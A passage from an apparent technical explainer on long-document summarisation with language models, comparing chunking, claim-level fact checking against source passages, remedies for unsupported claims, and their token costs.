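Overlapping chunks, by repeating the end of one at the start of the next, seems to help little. Xu and colleagues tried a 1,000-token overlap with Llama-70B on 128,000-token inputs and found mixed, mostly marginal gains. Overlap also creates duplicates that the developer has to remove. A Bangla summariser in *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026) repeats three sentences between chunks, then removes one of any pair of sentences from the chunk summaries whose shared words make up more than 75% of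 their combined vocabulary.

That rule can hide conflicts between facts. "The fire killed 30 people in the old town on Friday" and the same sentence with 47 in place of 30 share nine of eleven distinct words, or 82%, so the rule would delete one of the two death tolls. The system in Guan (2026), *Attributable by Construction*, merges two claims only if a model finds that each implies the other. Without that check, the share of merged pairs that really matched fell from 90% to 71%.

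A short note attached to every chunk is probably more useful than overlap. For Northmere, the note would give the reporting year, the units and the abbreviations, so that the input to a call covering page 90 would include the fact that the amounts are in thousands of pounds.

Within each chunk, the text can stay in its original order, with the instructions after it. The order of the chunk summaries in the merging call can be checked separately. That call's input is only about 2,900 tokens, so the developer can cheaply run it again with the summaries in reverse order and look for facts that change.

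Each chunk call writes about 300 words, which limits the errors that tend to accumulate late in long outputs. The merging call then condenses 1,800 words to 900. If readers will accept a summary divided by section, software can join shorter chunk summaries instead. This avoids merging errors, and the result in the example would be about 0.95 faithful even in the shallow case, apart from errors caused by splitting. However, the summary would not connect one part of the report with another.

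### Checking claims against the source

Whichever method produces the summary, you can check it by splitting it into single claims, finding the source passage for each and asking a model whether the passage supports the claim. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 do this, with measurable gains and some serious side effects.

Guan's system uses a model to extract claims and word-for-word quotes from each news article, and software locates the quotes. The model then writes sentences that cite those claims. A final step tests whether the cited passages support each sentence and every smaller fact in it, then repairs or drops the sentences that fail. On sets of news articles, this step raised an automatic faithfulness score from 0.86 to 0.91. Human annotators judged 89% of the system's claims fully supported, compared with 68% for a single call that cited whole passages. That gap reflects the whole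 design, since adding the same checker to the single-call summaries raised a different faithfulness score only from 0.75 to 0.79 and sharply reduced coverage.

Checking a claim against selected evidence also seems to work much better than checking it against the whole source. In Metropolitansky and Larson's tests on summaries of 22 books, GPT-4.1 Mini caught 18% of the unsupported claims when given each book in full, and Gemini 1.5 Pro caught 31%. VeriTrail, which selects evidence first, caught 71% to 87%, depending on its settings. It ran on GPT-4o, so part of the gap may come from the model. VeriTrail's balanced accuracy was 7 to 8 points higher than that of GPT-4o given only the 15 passages most similar to each claim.

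Choosing a remedy for a flagged claim is a separate decision. Mulakkayala and colleagues took 916 answers that a detector had flagged as containing unsupported content, split them into 7,926 claims and compared three remedies. The table shows the results from one of their three judges, Llama-3.1-70B.

| Action on unsupported claims | Claims kept | Answers still judged to contain unsupported content |
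|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.4% |
| Delete | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Replace with source text | 71.6% | 69.1% |
| Rewrite | 79.3% | 70.5% |

All three judges ranked the remedies in this order but disagreed widely about the size of the effect. Deletion lowered the share of faulty answers by 39 percentage points according to one judge and by 4 according to another. The judges were also too strict, since even the most lenient one flagged 74% of the answers that human annotators marked as clean.

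The verifier that chose which claims to repair caught 86% of the unsupported claims, but the annotators had not marked 60% of the claims it flagged. As a result, the system edited 83.5% of the clean answers. One claim was that a woman was arrested on 26 March and could face 15 years in prison. Only the date lacked support, but deleting the claim also removed the prison term. Mulakkayala and colleagues point out that a system can improve its score just by deleting more of the answer.

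False alarms matter even more when most claims are correct. Suppose the Northmere summary makes 60 claims and 90.7% are faithful. The next table shows the result of applying the error rates from the two studies and deleting every flagged claim.

| Check | Correct claims left | Wrong claims left | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4 | 5.6 | 90.7% |
| Mulakkayala and colleagues' verifier | 39.7 | 0.8 | 98.0% |
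| VeriTrail, stopping at the first "not supported" verdict | 45.0 | 0.8 | 98.3% |
| VeriTrail, always tracing back to the source | 52.4 | 1.6 | 97.0% |

The studies used different texts, so the table can't be used to rank the verifiers, but it does show that a small gain in faithfulness can mean losing a quarter of the correct content. The first verifier would flag about 20 claims, 15 of them correct.

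Such a check is better used to decide which claims to examine more closely. *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026) describes a system in which a first pass labels every claim, and an agent that uses more compute re-examines only those that seem to contradict the source. A person could also do the second step. Guan's annotators took 31 seconds per claim when the summary cited whole documents and 9 seconds when it cited exact passages, so 20 flagged claims would take about ten minutes with document citations and three with passage citations.

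Some details of the check can undo its benefits. The news system in *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) checks at most ten claims per summary, which would leave 50 of Northmere's claims unchecked. Passages also need their headings. VeriTrail rejected a correct claim about Nike's North American sales because it had selected the right line but not the heading "North America" several lines above. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a reviser can also replace a supported clause while fixing the one next to it.

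### Cost in calls and tokens

The next table assumes 500 tokens of instructions and notes per call, 400-token chunk summaries and a 1,200-token final summary. The claim check takes one call to list 60 claims, then one call per claim, each with a 300-token passage found by search software. Output tokens usually cost more than input tokens, so the last column counts each output token as four input tokens, the ratio in the GPT-4o mini prices that *Chain of Summaries* (2025) uses.

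| Method | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost relative to one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 1 | 60,500 | 1,200 | 1.0 |
| Six chunks, one merge | 7 | 65,900 | 3,600 | 1.2 |
| Six chunks, two levels of merging | 9 | 68,100 | 4,800 | 1.3 |
| Incremental updating | 6 | 69,000 | 7,200 | 1.5 |
| Five section orders, one merge | 6 | 309,000 | 7,200 | 5.2 |
| One pass with claim check | 62 | 110,200 | 5,400 | 2.0 |
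| Six chunks, one merge, claim check | 68 | 115,600 | 7,800 | 2.2 |

Splitting reduces attention computation but doesn't save money for a developer who pays by the token. Merging adds little cost. The claim check doubles the bill, and sending the whole report with every call would make it far more expensive, at about 3.6 million input tokens.

More elaborate systems cost more. Guan's cost about eight times as much as a single call and added 65 seconds of machine time per summary. By the annotators' timings, the time saved makes up for that delay once a reader checks three claims. Repeated refinement is also expensive. *Chain of Summaries* estimates that ten rounds on a 10,000-token document use about 133,000 tokens.

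### When each method makes sense

One pass is the better default when the source fits easily in the context window, the sweep finds only a shallow dip, and the task depends on links across the whole text. In Xu and colleagues' tests, splitting helped with summaries and questions but not with identifying a masked speaker in a long script, where the clues were spread throughout. *Periscope* (2026) tests a small model on questions about long documents, comparing reading the whole input with selecting chunks of it. Reading everything was 3.9 points better on the short inputs, all of which fitted in the window. Selecting chunks was 3.3 points better on the medium inputs, many of which didn't fit, and the two methods tied on the longest.

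Reordering makes sense when the input is a set of separate documents, a search system can identify the relevant ones, and the output needs only those. It takes almost no extra work once the sweep has shown which position is best.

Splitting is worth the extra calls when the source exceeds or nearly fills the window, when the sweep finds a deep dip, when missing a fact is worse than getting one wrong, or when the output can stay divided by section. For Northmere, one pass with a claim check would be better if the dip were shallow. With the deep dip, splitting the source into six chunks and merging once would be more faithful, even if the merge corrupted one correct statement in ten.
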